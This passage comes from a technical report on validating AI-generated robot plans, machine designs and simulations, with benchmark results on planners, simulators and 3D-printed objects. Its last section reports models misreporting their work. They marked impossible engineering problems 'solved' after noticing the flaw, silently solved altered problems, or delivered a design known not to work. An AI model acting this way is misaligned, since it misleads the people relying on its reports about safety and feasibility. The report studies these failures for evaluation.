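The most direct remedy is to give the validator rules from an independent source, such as the robot's manual or an engineer who hasn't seen the planner's rules. A plan that passes under one set of rules and fails under the other points to a mistake in one of them. Hiding the validator's rules from the planner does not make them independent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues hid the validator's rules, but GPT-5 had written the planners' task descriptions from those same rules, so an error in them would have reached both the planners and the validator. That was acceptable in their study, which tested whether language models could plan within given rules, but it would not be enough for a real robot.

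A reviewer can also look for missing effects in the rules by listing, for each fact, the actions that make it true and the actions that make it false. In the faulty blocks world, putting down and stacking make "hand empty" true, but only picking up makes it false. Unstacking also fills the hand, so its rule is missing that effect. Testing whether one action undoes another would miss this fault, because stacking marks the hand as empty even if unstacking never marked it as full. Unstacking C and stacking it back on A therefore restores the starting state.

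Breaking an action into smaller ones can expose other omissions. In an example from Kienle and colleagues, the rule for picking up an object lists only one effect, that the robot holds it. The smaller actions that carry this out also leave the gripper closed and a drawer open. If the next step requires an open gripper, the plan is valid at the upper level but fails when the robot executes it.

Tantakoun and colleagues propose giving this review to a language model. The model would restate each step in plain language, judge whether the plan makes sense and suggest changes to the rules. They planned to test this approach on rules with deliberately added or deleted conditions, but the paper reports no results.

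*Invariants* are statements that must be true in every state, such as "one hand holds at most one object" or "a hand that holds something is not empty". A validator can check them after each step, even if the wrong rule hasn't been identified. In the faulty plan, the state after step 1 describes the hand as both holding C and empty, so the check fails before the robot reaches for a second block. Invariants have to fit the robot. In another test domain the robot has two grippers, and a limit of one object for the whole robot would reject plans that work.

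The remaining remedy is to compare the predicted state with an observed one. Kienle and colleagues do this in a simulator. Before each action, their system checks that the preconditions hold in the simulated scene. It then runs the robot skill for that action and compares the changes in the scene with the effects in the rule. Small programs use the simulator's data to check whether a fact such as "the gripper holds the bulb" is true. This comparison would expose the faulty unstacking rule after one step, because the predicted state would include an empty hand and the observed state would not.

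This comparison matters most for general-purpose skills, which often give no error message when they fail to achieve anything. A gripper can close on empty air without any fault in its motors. However, the language model can invent new facts for its rules, and the system has no program to check those facts. The method also can't expose an error that the simulator shares.

### Errors that do not stop a plan

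Ordinary action rules leave out many effects because no later precondition depends on them. If a robot cuts raw chicken and then slices lettuce on the same board, every step is possible, but the lettuce is unsafe to eat. Lu and colleagues call such errors *latent failures*, as opposed to *immediate failures*, which violate a precondition.

The SIMMER kitchen tracks the missing effects. Raw meat contaminates any surface it touches, and that surface contaminates the next food it touches. After the last step, the program checks whether any served food is still contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and whether any appliance is still on. Not every latent failure makes a plan infeasible. For example, leaving the stove on does not spoil the dish.

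Between 29 and 56 of each model's 100 plans had at least one latent failure, and between 20 and 45 had one that no later action could undo. For example, salt left out of a soup can be added later, but baking powder left out of a cake can't be added once the cake is baked.

Stopping a plan at its first violated precondition does not address these errors. The table compares GPT-5.4's results when it planned the same tasks in different ways. In ReAct and Inner Monologue, the model receives the updated state after each action and then chooses the next one.

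| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Faultless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Whole plan, then one review with a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Whole plan, predicting and checking each step | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback after each step nearly eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose by more than 70%. The feedback included no information about contamination, and the model had more chances to spread it because it took extra actions to recover from mistakes.

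The last row overstates the benefit of checking each step, because GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort there and at low effort in the first row. DeepSeek V3.2 gives a fairer comparison because its settings did not change. Its immediate failures fell from 4.88 to 1.66 per plan and its latent failures from 1.66 to 1.23. The counts per plan are less reliable than the share of faultless plans, because the program continues after a violation and one forgotten "put down" can cause several later errors.

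### Whether the robot can make each motion

A step can satisfy all its written preconditions and still be physically impossible for the robot. For example, a robot may have to take a cup from behind a jug at the back of a shelf. The written preconditions are only that the robot's hand is empty and the cup is on the shelf. They omit three geometric conditions. The gripper must fit around the cup, some set of joint angles must put the gripper there, and the arm must be able to get there without hitting anything.

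Whether a step is possible can depend on how the robot carried out an earlier one. A grip from above may be the easiest way to lift the cup but leave no room for the hand when the robot sets the cup down under a low shelf. A checker that tests each step separately would pass both, although no single grip works for both. The checker therefore has to carry the chosen grip forward from step to step, as it does the written state.

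When the search for a motion fails, the system should send the reason back to the part that chose the steps. If the arm kept hitting the jug, the planner can add a precondition that the space in front of the cup is free, so that the new plan moves the jug first. In Kienle and colleagues' system, a language model receives either the error message or the difference between the expected and observed effects. It attributes the failure to the action rule, the plan or the choice of robot skill, and the system replans from there.

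A failed search for a motion doesn't prove that none exists, just as a series of failed designs doesn't prove that no design works. Many motion planners draw random arm positions, discard those that collide with something, and try to connect the rest into a path. Suppose the only way past the jug requires each of three joints to be within a particular 5% of its range. Only one arm position in 8,000 meets that condition. A search that draws 8,000 positions will find no such position 37% of the time, and one that draws 40,000 will find none 0.7% of the time. Drawing more positions makes this failure less likely but never rules it out.

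Written rules can support a firmer conclusion. Three blocks and one hand have only 22 possible states, so a program can list them all and confirm that none has A on B and B on A at once. Arm positions vary continuously, so no program can list them all, and proving a goal impossible requires a limit, such as the arm's reach. If an arm bolted to a table can reach 85 centimetres and the cup is 95 centimetres away, the arm cannot reach the cup however it moves. Without such a limit, the verdict stays "unknown".

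Because motion searches are slow, some systems use *learned feasibility predictors*, which estimate from a description of the scene whether a step will work. SayCan, an early robot planner that Lu and colleagues review, uses learned value functions to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from the current state. Such predictors are safest when used only to decide which plans to check first. Suppose a planner has 20 candidate plans, only one of which works, and each takes ten seconds to check. Checking them in random order takes 105 seconds on average. A predictor that ranks the working plan among the top three cuts this to 30 seconds or less. If the predictor ranks that plan last, the planner still finds it eventually, but not if the predictor is allowed to reject plans and rejects that one.

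A predictor trained on the results of earlier motion searches will also learn their mistakes, such as treating a motion as infeasible because the search failed to find it. A planner that looks for high-scoring steps can also select ones that the predictor wrongly rates as feasible, so a step with a high score still needs a motion search.

### How language models perform under a validator

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested language models on 50 tasks in five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. The researchers made ten of the tasks impossible by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in a destination city. Four models attempted every task nine times, once with each of six prompting methods and three kinds of agent, for 1,800 runs in all.

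The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for such models. The success rates therefore probably understate what current models can do.

When a model had to write the whole plan in advance, the best combination solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks included an action whose preconditions did not hold, and these made up 89% of the failed plans. Only 2.5% to 9% of plans could be executed from start to finish but missed the goal. A validator that checked only preconditions would therefore have caught most of the failed plans.

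More search did not help. *Tree of Thoughts*, in which a model proposes several continuations, scores them itself and keeps the best, lowered success for three of the four models. It used about 22 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as a direct request.

The agents acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any time, but one action with an unmet precondition ended the run. The best agent solved 16 of 40 tasks. This setting was no harder than planning in advance, because an agent could have read the task, written a full plan and then carried it out within the call limit. The agents inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs in which they acted, they never inspected it.

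Any system could also declare a goal unachievable.

| | Declared unachievable | Not declared |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no solution (360 runs) | 32 | 328 |
| Solvable tasks (1,440 runs) | 1 | 1,439 |

When a model declared a goal unachievable in this test, that was strong evidence, since 32 of 33 declarations were right. However, the correct ones came from only a few tasks. Of the 22 from models writing whole plans, 13 were on a single task in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. The absence of a declaration was almost no evidence that a task could be solved, because tasks with no solution made up a fifth of all runs and 18.6% of the runs without a declaration. Nor does it prove that the model missed the obstacle, since agents sometimes notice one and continue anyway.

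Newer models also have trouble finding and repairing a flaw in someone else's plan. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 everyday tasks, each with video of the steps so far and a proposed continuation containing one planted flaw. The model had to identify the wrong step and the type of error, then repair the plan with as few changes as possible. GPT-4o scored 25.4 out of 100, GPT-6-Astra scored 39.8, and a small model the researchers had trained on related examples scored 41.8.

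Another language model, GPT-5.6-sol, assigned these scores, grading each answer's diagnosis and repair together. An answer that got both broadly right but explained little earned between 25 and 50. The scores therefore don't show what share of the flaws the models located. An average of 40 could mean that a model found every flaw but explained it poorly, or that it answered 40 items perfectly and failed the other 60.

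The small model's two-point lead is also weak evidence, because GPT-5.6-sol wrote the small model's training examples and graded its answers during part of its training. On this and five related tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored answers an average of three points higher than human graders did. One recurring disagreement was over repairs that left out a physical state needed to carry out the plan. A validator with the right rules would catch such omissions.

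### What kind of feedback helps

Feedback helps most when it contains information the planner lacked. Kienle and colleagues tested the same language model on two sets of tasks, with and without simulator reports.

| Method, all with GPT-4.1-mini | Delivery tasks solved | Household tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1 of 21 | 3 of 24 |
| Language model with simulator reports | 17 of 21 | 13 of 24 |
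| LODGE, which also corrects its action rules | 20 of 21 | 13 of 24 |

The model with simulator reports could revise its plan up to 20 times, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. Correcting the rules as well made little difference to these scores, but the system can reuse corrected rules in later tasks. When it reused them on household tasks, the average number of replanning rounds in successful runs fell from eight to six.

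Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed each action before the agent took it, but it did not help. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state. Precondition violations ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The share of runs that used up their permitted calls rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejected proposal counted as a call.

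The checklist review in SIMMER appears to contradict this, because GPT-5.4's failures fell by 43% when it reviewed its own plan. But the checklist named particular hazards that the original instructions did not mention, such as touching ready-to-eat food after raw meat without washing hands. The review also required a capable model. Gemini 3 Flash's errors rose from 2.47 to 3.01 per plan after the review.

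Which errors a check removes depends on what it looks for. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 track only the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When the model checked only for hazards, latent failures halved and immediate failures barely changed.

A useful message from a validator includes the step that failed, the unmet precondition and the earlier step that caused the problem. For the three-step block plan, it could be: "Step 2, pick up A: the hand is not empty. It has held C since step 1." The planner can then add a step to put C down first. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend placing a validator between the agent and the world, so that an action with an unmet precondition triggers a message instead of causing an accident. They did not test whether their agents would recover after receiving one.

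## Simulating a design, building it, and correcting the simulator

A machine can stay within every physical limit, follow a valid sequence of steps and still get stuck. Whether it does depends on how its parts slip, bend and push on each other over time, and engineers can usually find that out only by simulating the machine or building it. Before each simulation in one variant of RoboBuilder, the robot-design benchmark, software compared the robot's clearance, reach, mass and motor strength with numerical requirements that the agent had set. Of the 88 designs by the agent Opus 5.5 that met every requirement, 67 still failed in simulation, mostly by getting stuck.

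An agent searching for designs that pass in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, just as planners exploit errors in learned models. The usual measure of the damage is the *sim-to-real gap*, the share of designs that pass in simulation but fail when built.

### Fifteen passes and no crossings

Nehme and colleagues gave their agents a stock of about 3,000 toy-brick parts of 132 types, including motors, gears and wheels. The ten obstacles included a ramp, a rope, a seesaw and a wall, and each of the ten had three levels of difficulty. A robot had to reach the goal within a time limit and stay upright there for five seconds, with no sensors for correcting its course. To pass in simulation, it had to succeed from its planned start, from a start 1 millimetre to the side, and with its commands 50 milliseconds late.

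The simulator ran on MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and took friction, joint strength and motor power from public part data and estimates. Of the 22 initial designs, 15 passed in simulation. All 15 failed on the real course, so the gap was 100%. With only 15 robots tested, the true success rate for such designs could still be as high as about 20%, but passing in this simulator was clearly weak evidence that a robot would work.

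### Measuring the parts and filming the robots

Opus 5.5 then began correcting the simulator by asking the researchers for bench tests, which measure one property of one part at a time.

| Bench test | Result | Value for the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt a course board until a plain brick slides | 23° | Friction coefficient of 0.42 (the tangent of 23°) |
| Hang bricks from a motor held by four studs until it comes off | 515 g | Each stud holds 1.26 N |
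| Hang beams 105 mm out on a brick held by two studs until it peels off | 35–47 g | The joint holds 36–48 N mm |
| Hang beams on a joint with a friction pin until it turns | | The pin holds 4.5 N mm |

The simulator assumed that a friction pin could resist a torque of 24.5 newton-millimetres, enough to hold up a 25-gram weight at the end of a 10-centimetre arm. A real pin holds less than 5 grams at that distance. Any design that relied on such a joint to stay rigid was likely to fold up on the course, however well it did in simulation.

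Bench tests miss effects that nobody thought to measure. To find these, the researchers filmed robots on the courses over five rounds and divided the runs into a training set and a validation set. The agent compared each training video with the simulation of the same run, moment by moment. Where the two diverged, it adjusted parameters and added physics that the simulator lacked. For example, a robot's battery box came off on a steep ramp, so the agent made stud joints separate under overload. In another run, the motor whined while the wheels stood still, so the agent let loosely built bevel gears slip. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the training runs and the change also held up on the validation runs.

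The corrected simulator predicted the outcome of 35 of the 38 labelled runs, including 9 of the 10 validation runs. The validation score slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy because those runs were also used to decide which changes to keep, so new designs provide a better test.

### How many passes held

Four agents then designed robots with the corrected simulator: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had 30 simulations per task. If it failed, it got 30 more and a custom 3D-printed part. The simulator helped the agents greatly. Opus 5.5, for example, passed 2 of the 30 tasks with a single attempt and no simulator, and 24 with repeated attempts in the simulator.

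The researchers built 86 of the robots that passed and counted a robot as successful if it crossed at least once in up to three tries.

| Level | Tasks attempted | Passed in simulation | Built and tested | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| All | 120 | 86 | 86 | 57 (66%) |

Requiring only one success in three tries made little difference. The 49 robots that crossed at the two easier levels did so 127 times in total, an average of 2.6 times each.

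The gap had therefore fallen from 100% to 34%. The two figures come from different designs, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the change is too large to be due to chance. The simulator still did worse on new designs than on the filmed runs, probably in part because of the optimizer's curse, since an agent may try dozens of designs before it submits one that passes. The gap also seems to widen with difficulty, perhaps because a higher wall or a tighter time limit leaves less room for error. But there were only 19 robots at level 3, so the true share there could be anywhere from about 20% to 67%.

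Robots with fewer pieces did better. In a randomly chosen pair of one robot that crossed and one that failed, the one that crossed has fewer pieces about two times in three. The agents had little reason to keep their robots simple, and the median passing robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the passing robot with the fewest pieces for the same task. Some failures came from uneven assembly or gears fitted too tightly, which a simulation that assumes perfect assembly cannot show.

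The table doesn't measure false rejections, because nobody built the designs that failed in simulation. A separate task gives some evidence about them. Each agent designed one robot for all ten level-1 obstacles, and the researchers tried the four robots on every course, whatever the simulator had predicted. The robots crossed 19 of 40 courses, the same total as in simulation, but two robots each crossed one more than predicted and the other two each crossed one fewer. GPT-6.1 Sol's robot had failed one course in simulation only when its commands started 50 milliseconds late.

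### Sending each failure back to its designer

After every real failure at levels 1 and 2, the agent that had designed the robot had to watch the videos and write a record of each try before it could run any simulations. In each record, the agent listed at least five timed events, what each motor did, and at least three differences between the video and the simulation. It also identified the part that failed and attributed the failure to the design, the simulator or the assembly.

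The agent could then correct its own copy of the simulator. It could change two parameters, add one and edit up to 150 lines of code, but it had to cite video evidence for each change. The correction could not mention a particular course, design or part name. Most importantly, the correction counted only if the robot that had failed on the real course now failed in simulation the way it had in the video.

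Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels for the level-2 bumps. It crossed in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulator's friction value for hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then got stuck in the same way. The agent's new design had leg-like wheels driven through worm gears, and it crossed both in simulation and on the real course.

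Without this rule, an agent could blame the simulator, change something irrelevant and design its next robot around the same error. The rule still leaves room for wrong explanations. Suppose a robot stalls halfway up a ramp. Reducing the grip, weakening the motor or stiffening the gears in the simulator would each reproduce the stall, but these explanations call for different repairs, and better tyres won't help if the motor is too weak. The video can often settle this, since spinning wheels suggest poor grip and stationary wheels suggest a problem with the motor or gears. This is a good reason to make the agent describe the video before it changes the simulator.

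The test would be stronger if it also required robots that succeeded in reality to succeed in the corrected simulator. Halving the friction everywhere, for example, would make many failed robots fail in simulation, but it would also make robots fail that had crossed the real course. Nehme and colleagues did not check their corrections against other filmed runs, and they used each correction for only one redesign. Anyone who wants to keep a corrected simulator should first rerun every filmed robot in it, including those that worked, which requires no new building.

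### Testing a redesign across uncertain values

A video seldom shows the exact value of a parameter, so the agents could give a range instead. They did this most often for motor torque, friction and rope tension. Each redesign that passed the ordinary test then went through five more simulations, with the uncertain values drawn at random from their ranges. These runs also varied the speed and torque of each motor, with a standard deviation of 8%, and the starting angles of wheels and legs. The researchers built a redesign only if it passed at least three of the five.

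| Share of plausible conditions in which a design works | Chance of passing at least 3 of 5 | Chance of passing all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

Accepting a design if it passes at least three of five simulations removes most of the very fragile designs but lets through half of those that work only half the time. Requiring five passes would remove nearly all of these, but also two-thirds of the designs that work 80% of the time. Running more simulations separates these two groups better than moving the threshold does, and is usually worth the computing time when the alternative is a two-hour build.

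### What the rise to 93% measures

At the two easier levels, 49 of 67 robots (73%) crossed on the first attempt. Of the 18 that failed, 13 crossed after a redesign, four failed again after a redesign, and one had no redesign that passed the vote. That brings the total to 62 of 67 (93%).

The researchers built 17 redesigns in this group, and 13 crossed. That is 76%, hardly better than the first designs, so the simulator's passes had not become 93% reliable. Most of the rise comes from having a second attempt. If the agents had simply tried again and succeeded 73% of the time, they would also have fixed about 13 of the 18 failures.

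The videos may well have helped anyway. The agents had already failed these tasks once, so without the videos, the pass rate on their second attempts might have been much lower than 73%. The agents also seem to have used what they saw. They usually replaced the mechanism when a robot had failed partway across, and adjusted the existing machine when it had barely started. All seven robots with a new mechanism crossed, as did five of the seven with an adjusted one. (These counts include one robot that the pass rates leave out.) Measuring the benefit would require comparing redesigns by three groups of agents: one told only that its robot had failed, one that watched the video, and one that watched it but could not change the simulator. Nehme and colleagues think the gains came mainly from redesigning after watching the failure, but they did not isolate the effect of the simulator corrections.

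The redesigns also ran on the same courses as the robots they replaced, so the 93% measures recovery from a known failure and is little evidence of how a corrected simulator would do on a new obstacle. The researchers filmed each course with a single fixed camera and did not measure forces, so different parameter values might fit the videos equally well. They built each design only once, so it is hard to tell whether a failure came from the design or from how it was built.

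### Generated objects that break when dropped

The same problem arises with programs that generate 3D shapes for printing. In *MechStyle*, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to restyle 30 popular printable objects, such as a pen holder and a phone stand, in six ways each, including "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". All 30 were strong enough before restyling. The researchers simulated dropping each restyled object from 1.5 metres and compared its highest stress with 45.6 megapascals, the stress at which PLA, a common printing plastic, starts to deform permanently. Only 46 of the 180 restyled objects, or 26%, stayed below that stress.

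The result depended on both the style and the object. In the "brick" style, the pen holder's stress reached four times the limit, but the phone stand passed. The pen holder passed in the "green" style, which barely changed its shape.

MechStyle runs the simulation while the generator is still reshaping the object. The generator moves points on the object's surface in 200 small steps, and MechStyle reduces the movement wherever the stress is high. In the simplest version, it multiplies each movement by one minus the ratio of the local stress to a critical value, so a point at 75% of the critical value moves a quarter as far as it otherwise would. Faruqi and colleagues set the critical value at a fifth of the plastic's yield stress, which leaves a margin for error.

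A simulation takes 4.6 minutes and a reshaping step less than three seconds, so simulating every step would take about 15.5 hours per object. MechStyle can instead simulate only when the surface has moved by a set fraction of the local thickness, and simulate sooner where the stress is already high. Across twelve combinations of simulation schedule and restriction, between 80% and 100% of the objects passed.

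These percentages all come from simulation. Faruqi and colleagues used the same simulated drop to guide the reshaping and to test the finished objects, so the 100% shows that their method can produce objects that pass its own simulated test. They acknowledge that print settings and ways of using an object can cause failures that the simulation leaves out. The 26% has the same weakness, but it is less likely to reflect shapes that exploit errors in the simulator, because the generator had not been searching for shapes that would pass.

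In *PhysiOpt* (Zhan, Jambon and colleagues, 2025), the user describes an object's intended use by specifying its material, where it rests and what load it carries. The program calculates how far the object will bend under that load, then adjusts the generator's internal description of the shape to make it perform better. MIT News reports that the whole process takes about half a minute per object. The researchers printed shapes from before and after the adjustment. Before it, an octopus-shaped chair sagged until its legs touched the ground, and a flamingo-shaped glass tipped over under very little weight. These examples show that such failures happen in printed objects, but not how often the program prevents them.

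The two programs test for different failures, so a designer who needs to rule out both has to run both simulations. A chair that survives a drop may still sag when someone sits on it, and a glass may shatter on the floor even though it stands firmly.

### A protein that did not fold as predicted

A laboratory mistake led to an unplanned test of four programs that predict how a protein folds. Because of a miscommunication, the lab made a version of the protein U1A with four amino acids replaced by ones that can carry an electric charge. Makhatadze reports in *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?* that the altered protein contained at least twice as much helical structure as the original, and that its molecules joined in groups of three, whereas the original's molecules stay single.

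AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predicted nearly the original shape, with an average difference of less than one ångström, about the width of an atom. The predicted shape placed two of the new chargeable groups deep in the protein's oily core. Burying a charge there takes a lot of energy, so this alone should have raised suspicion. But some real proteins have such groups in their cores, so the placement didn't prove the prediction impossible, and it was the measurements that showed it was wrong.

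RPI (2026), Makhatadze's university, says that every program tested in the study, which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, overestimated its own accuracy. It also says that such tools "routinely" produce impossible structures, a much broader claim than one altered protein can support. Makhatadze recommends checking predictions with molecular dynamics, which simulates the forces between atoms. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the patterns the predictors learned, although its force calculations are also approximate.

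### Choosing a simulator

The best simulator for checking a design is one that can show the failures the design is likely to have, even if it isn't the most detailed. A designer can test a simulator by listing those failures and, for each one, simulating a design that is known to fail in that way. If the simulated design works, the simulator cannot check for that failure. Simulating a robot with an overloaded stud joint would have shown in an afternoon that the first RoboBuilder simulator could not detect this failure.

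The simulator should also be as independent as possible of the planner's model. Running a design in a second physics engine can reveal errors in the first, such as the false contact that threw a can out of its basket. If someone copied the same wrong friction value into both engines, the second run won't reveal it, but a bench test can because it measures friction on the part itself.

A simulator is also a less independent check when the agent designing in it helped build it. Opus 5.5 corrected the RoboBuilder simulator and later designed robots in it, so the same misunderstanding of mechanics could have ended up in both the simulator and the designs. The results show no clear sign of this. Of its 24 simulated passes, 15 held up on the real course, compared with 42 of 62 for the other three agents, a difference that could easily be chance. A cautious team would still have a different model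 or person make the corrections and hold back some real runs until all the corrections were final.

### What to measure and what to vary

The most useful value to measure is one that could change whether the design is judged feasible. A designer can find such values by running the simulation with each uncertain value at the bottom and then at the top of its plausible range, and checking whether the judgment changes.

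| Uncertain value | Plausible range | Verdict at the bottom | Verdict at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque that a friction pin holds | 4–25 N mm | Fails | Passes |
| Friction between tyre and wall | 0.27–0.42 | Passes | Passes |
| Motor torque | 8% either way | Passes | Passes |

Here the pin comes first, since it is the only value that matters on its own. If it holds 4.5 newton-millimetres, the designer can reject the robot without building it. Poor grip and a weak motor may together stop a robot that could cope with either, so it is also worth running some simulations that draw all the values at random.

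After the measurements, the simulations should vary any values that are still uncertain or that change from run to run, such as battery charge or starting position. Even a careful measurement can leave a range of possible values. In the RoboBuilder tilt tests, a reference car slid at 23° in one orientation and at 15° in another, which correspond to friction coefficients of 0.42 and 0.27. A robot that needs a coefficient of at least 0.35 would pass a simulation that used 0.42 but fail one that used 0.27.

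Ranges that are too wide cause false rejections. If the range for friction went down to 0.1, the simulator would reject any robot that relies on tyre grip on a ramp steeper than about 6°, including many that work.

### When to build

Each RoboBuilder robot took about 43 seconds per piece to build, plus half an hour for repairs, resets and filming. Using a simulator to choose which designs to build makes sense only after its predictions have held up on a few real machines. The 26 robots built to correct the simulator were small, averaging about 43 pieces, and took around 27 hours in all. Without them, the researchers might have spent 156 hours on the main set of robots and seen nearly all of them fail.

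The gap also gives a rough idea of how many designs to build. If 77% of the designs that pass in simulation also work when built, as at level 1, building two gives more than a 90% chance that at least one works. At 42%, it takes five. This assumes that the designs fail independently. Five versions of the same car may all fail because of the same error in the simulator, so the designs should use different mechanisms.

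When a complete machine is too expensive to build repeatedly, engineers can test parts of it first. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a 2026 student competition in which seven teams had four weeks to design and build a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. One team, Fast and Fractured, had no experience with gas turbines and used AI heavily to compare designs. It was the only one of the three finalists whose small test combustor lit on the first attempt. But in the full engine test, the rotor rubbed against its housing and seized. A combustor test can't reveal a problem with the rotor's clearance, whether it comes from the design, the machining or the assembly.

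The winning team, 811 Crew, relied less on AI and more on its members' training, and its engine ran and produced thrust. Two engines are too few to separate the effect of AI from that of experience. The competition is better evidence about what limits the speed of such a project. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said it was manufacturing, not design or analysis.

A team that can build a few extra designs should include some that the simulator rejected, preferably ones that only just failed. If several of these work, the simulator is too strict and the agents have been discarding good designs, which the team would not discover by building only designs that passed.

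## Getting an agent to say that a goal is impossible

An agent can discover that a design cannot work and still deliver it as finished. Fable 5.1 did this with the beam whose gauge reading was inconsistent with its loads.

Yang and Wang measured how often this happens in two studies, both from October 2026. In the first, they gave 14 language models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and an impossible one that differed by a single value or assumption. Two independent solvers confirmed the answers and the flaws. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that some problems were impossible. They counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required answer.

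Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, Opus 5 rejected 23, and Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that solved more valid problems did not always reject more impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 other valid problems but rejected only seven of the impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. In all 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". Six of those 11 mentioned the correction in a field that a program could read, and the other five only in the surrounding text.

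Other models missed flaws for a different reason. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw, but it drew the wrong conclusion each time. A better way to report flaws would do little to help a model that misreads its own checks.

### Testing at known distances from failure

A model might also accept an overloaded beam because its calculations are too rough to detect the overload. Yang and Wang tested this in their second study, with 4,860 calls to 12 models. They set the loads on steel beams and the speeds of turbine disks at known percentages above or below the point where the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. In the main set, these margins ran from 0.3% to 30% for beams and from 0.3% to 6% for disks. In separate questions, they asked each model only to calculate the limit, without judging a load or speed.

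| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems refused (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

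Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected every impossible problem in a set with smaller margins, down to 0.01%. In total, each model rejected all 70 impossible problems and none of the 70 valid ones.

Opus 5 solved all 20 valid beam problems and calculated all ten limits accurately, but it rejected only one impossible beam. Typical errors in these limits were at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload, so rough arithmetic cannot explain why the model accepted beams loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse. Access to Python made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 replies in which Opus 5 accepted an impossible problem when it had Python, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

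Accepting a very small overload is easier to defend. The problems didn't specify whether their figures were exact or rounded. If they were rounded, every main-set beam overloaded by 3% or less could be feasible for some values that round to the given figures. The beams overloaded by 10% or more stayed impossible at every combination of extreme values Yang and Wang tried.

### One beam, four questions

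The beam that collapses at 1.701 times its reference load, and that the problem loads to 2.211 times, shows how a reply can be mostly right and still unsafe to use. The problem asks for four things:

1. The load at which some cross-section first yields completely.
2. Where this happens.
3. The largest load that can come and go repeatedly before the beam stops settling into elastic behaviour.
4. The bending left at the middle support after the load has risen to 2.211 and gone again.

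The first three answers don't depend on the figure of 2.211, so they remain valid. Only the fourth has no answer.

Opus 5 wrote that 2.211 exceeds the collapse factor of 1.701. It then gave a leftover bending moment of 24.5 kilonewton-metres, based on the beam's state at collapse, and marked the whole problem "solved".

The answer format does not explain why Opus 5 accepted impossible beams. A single status covered all four answers, so "cannot solve" would have discarded three correct ones. If this made models accept impossible beams, they should reject more often when they have fewer valid answers to lose. Yang and Wang tested this on new beams by asking for the leftover bending alone or together with other quantities. Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when it had no valid answers to lose and 18 of 20 when it had three.

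### Replies that solve a different problem

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted and answered 74 impossible problems in the main set. In 27 of the replies, the model stated the violation or printed a limit below the stated load or speed. In 29, the answers fit a changed problem. The other 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. A text-matching program sorted the replies, and another language model's labels matched the program's on 83 of 94 sampled replies. No person checked the results, so the counts are approximate.

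One of the beams shows how a small change can make an impossible problem solvable. Its first span is 7.7 metres long and built into a wall, with a load of 87 kilonewtons placed 2.9 metres from the wall and 4.8 metres from the middle support. The load factor λ multiplies this load. The span collapses when it can bend freely at three places: at the wall, under the load and at the middle support. At that point, the work done by the falling load equals the work that the three bending points absorb. For each metre that the load would fall,

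87λ = 181.4/2.9 + 181.4 × (1/2.9 + 1/4.8) + M/4.8.

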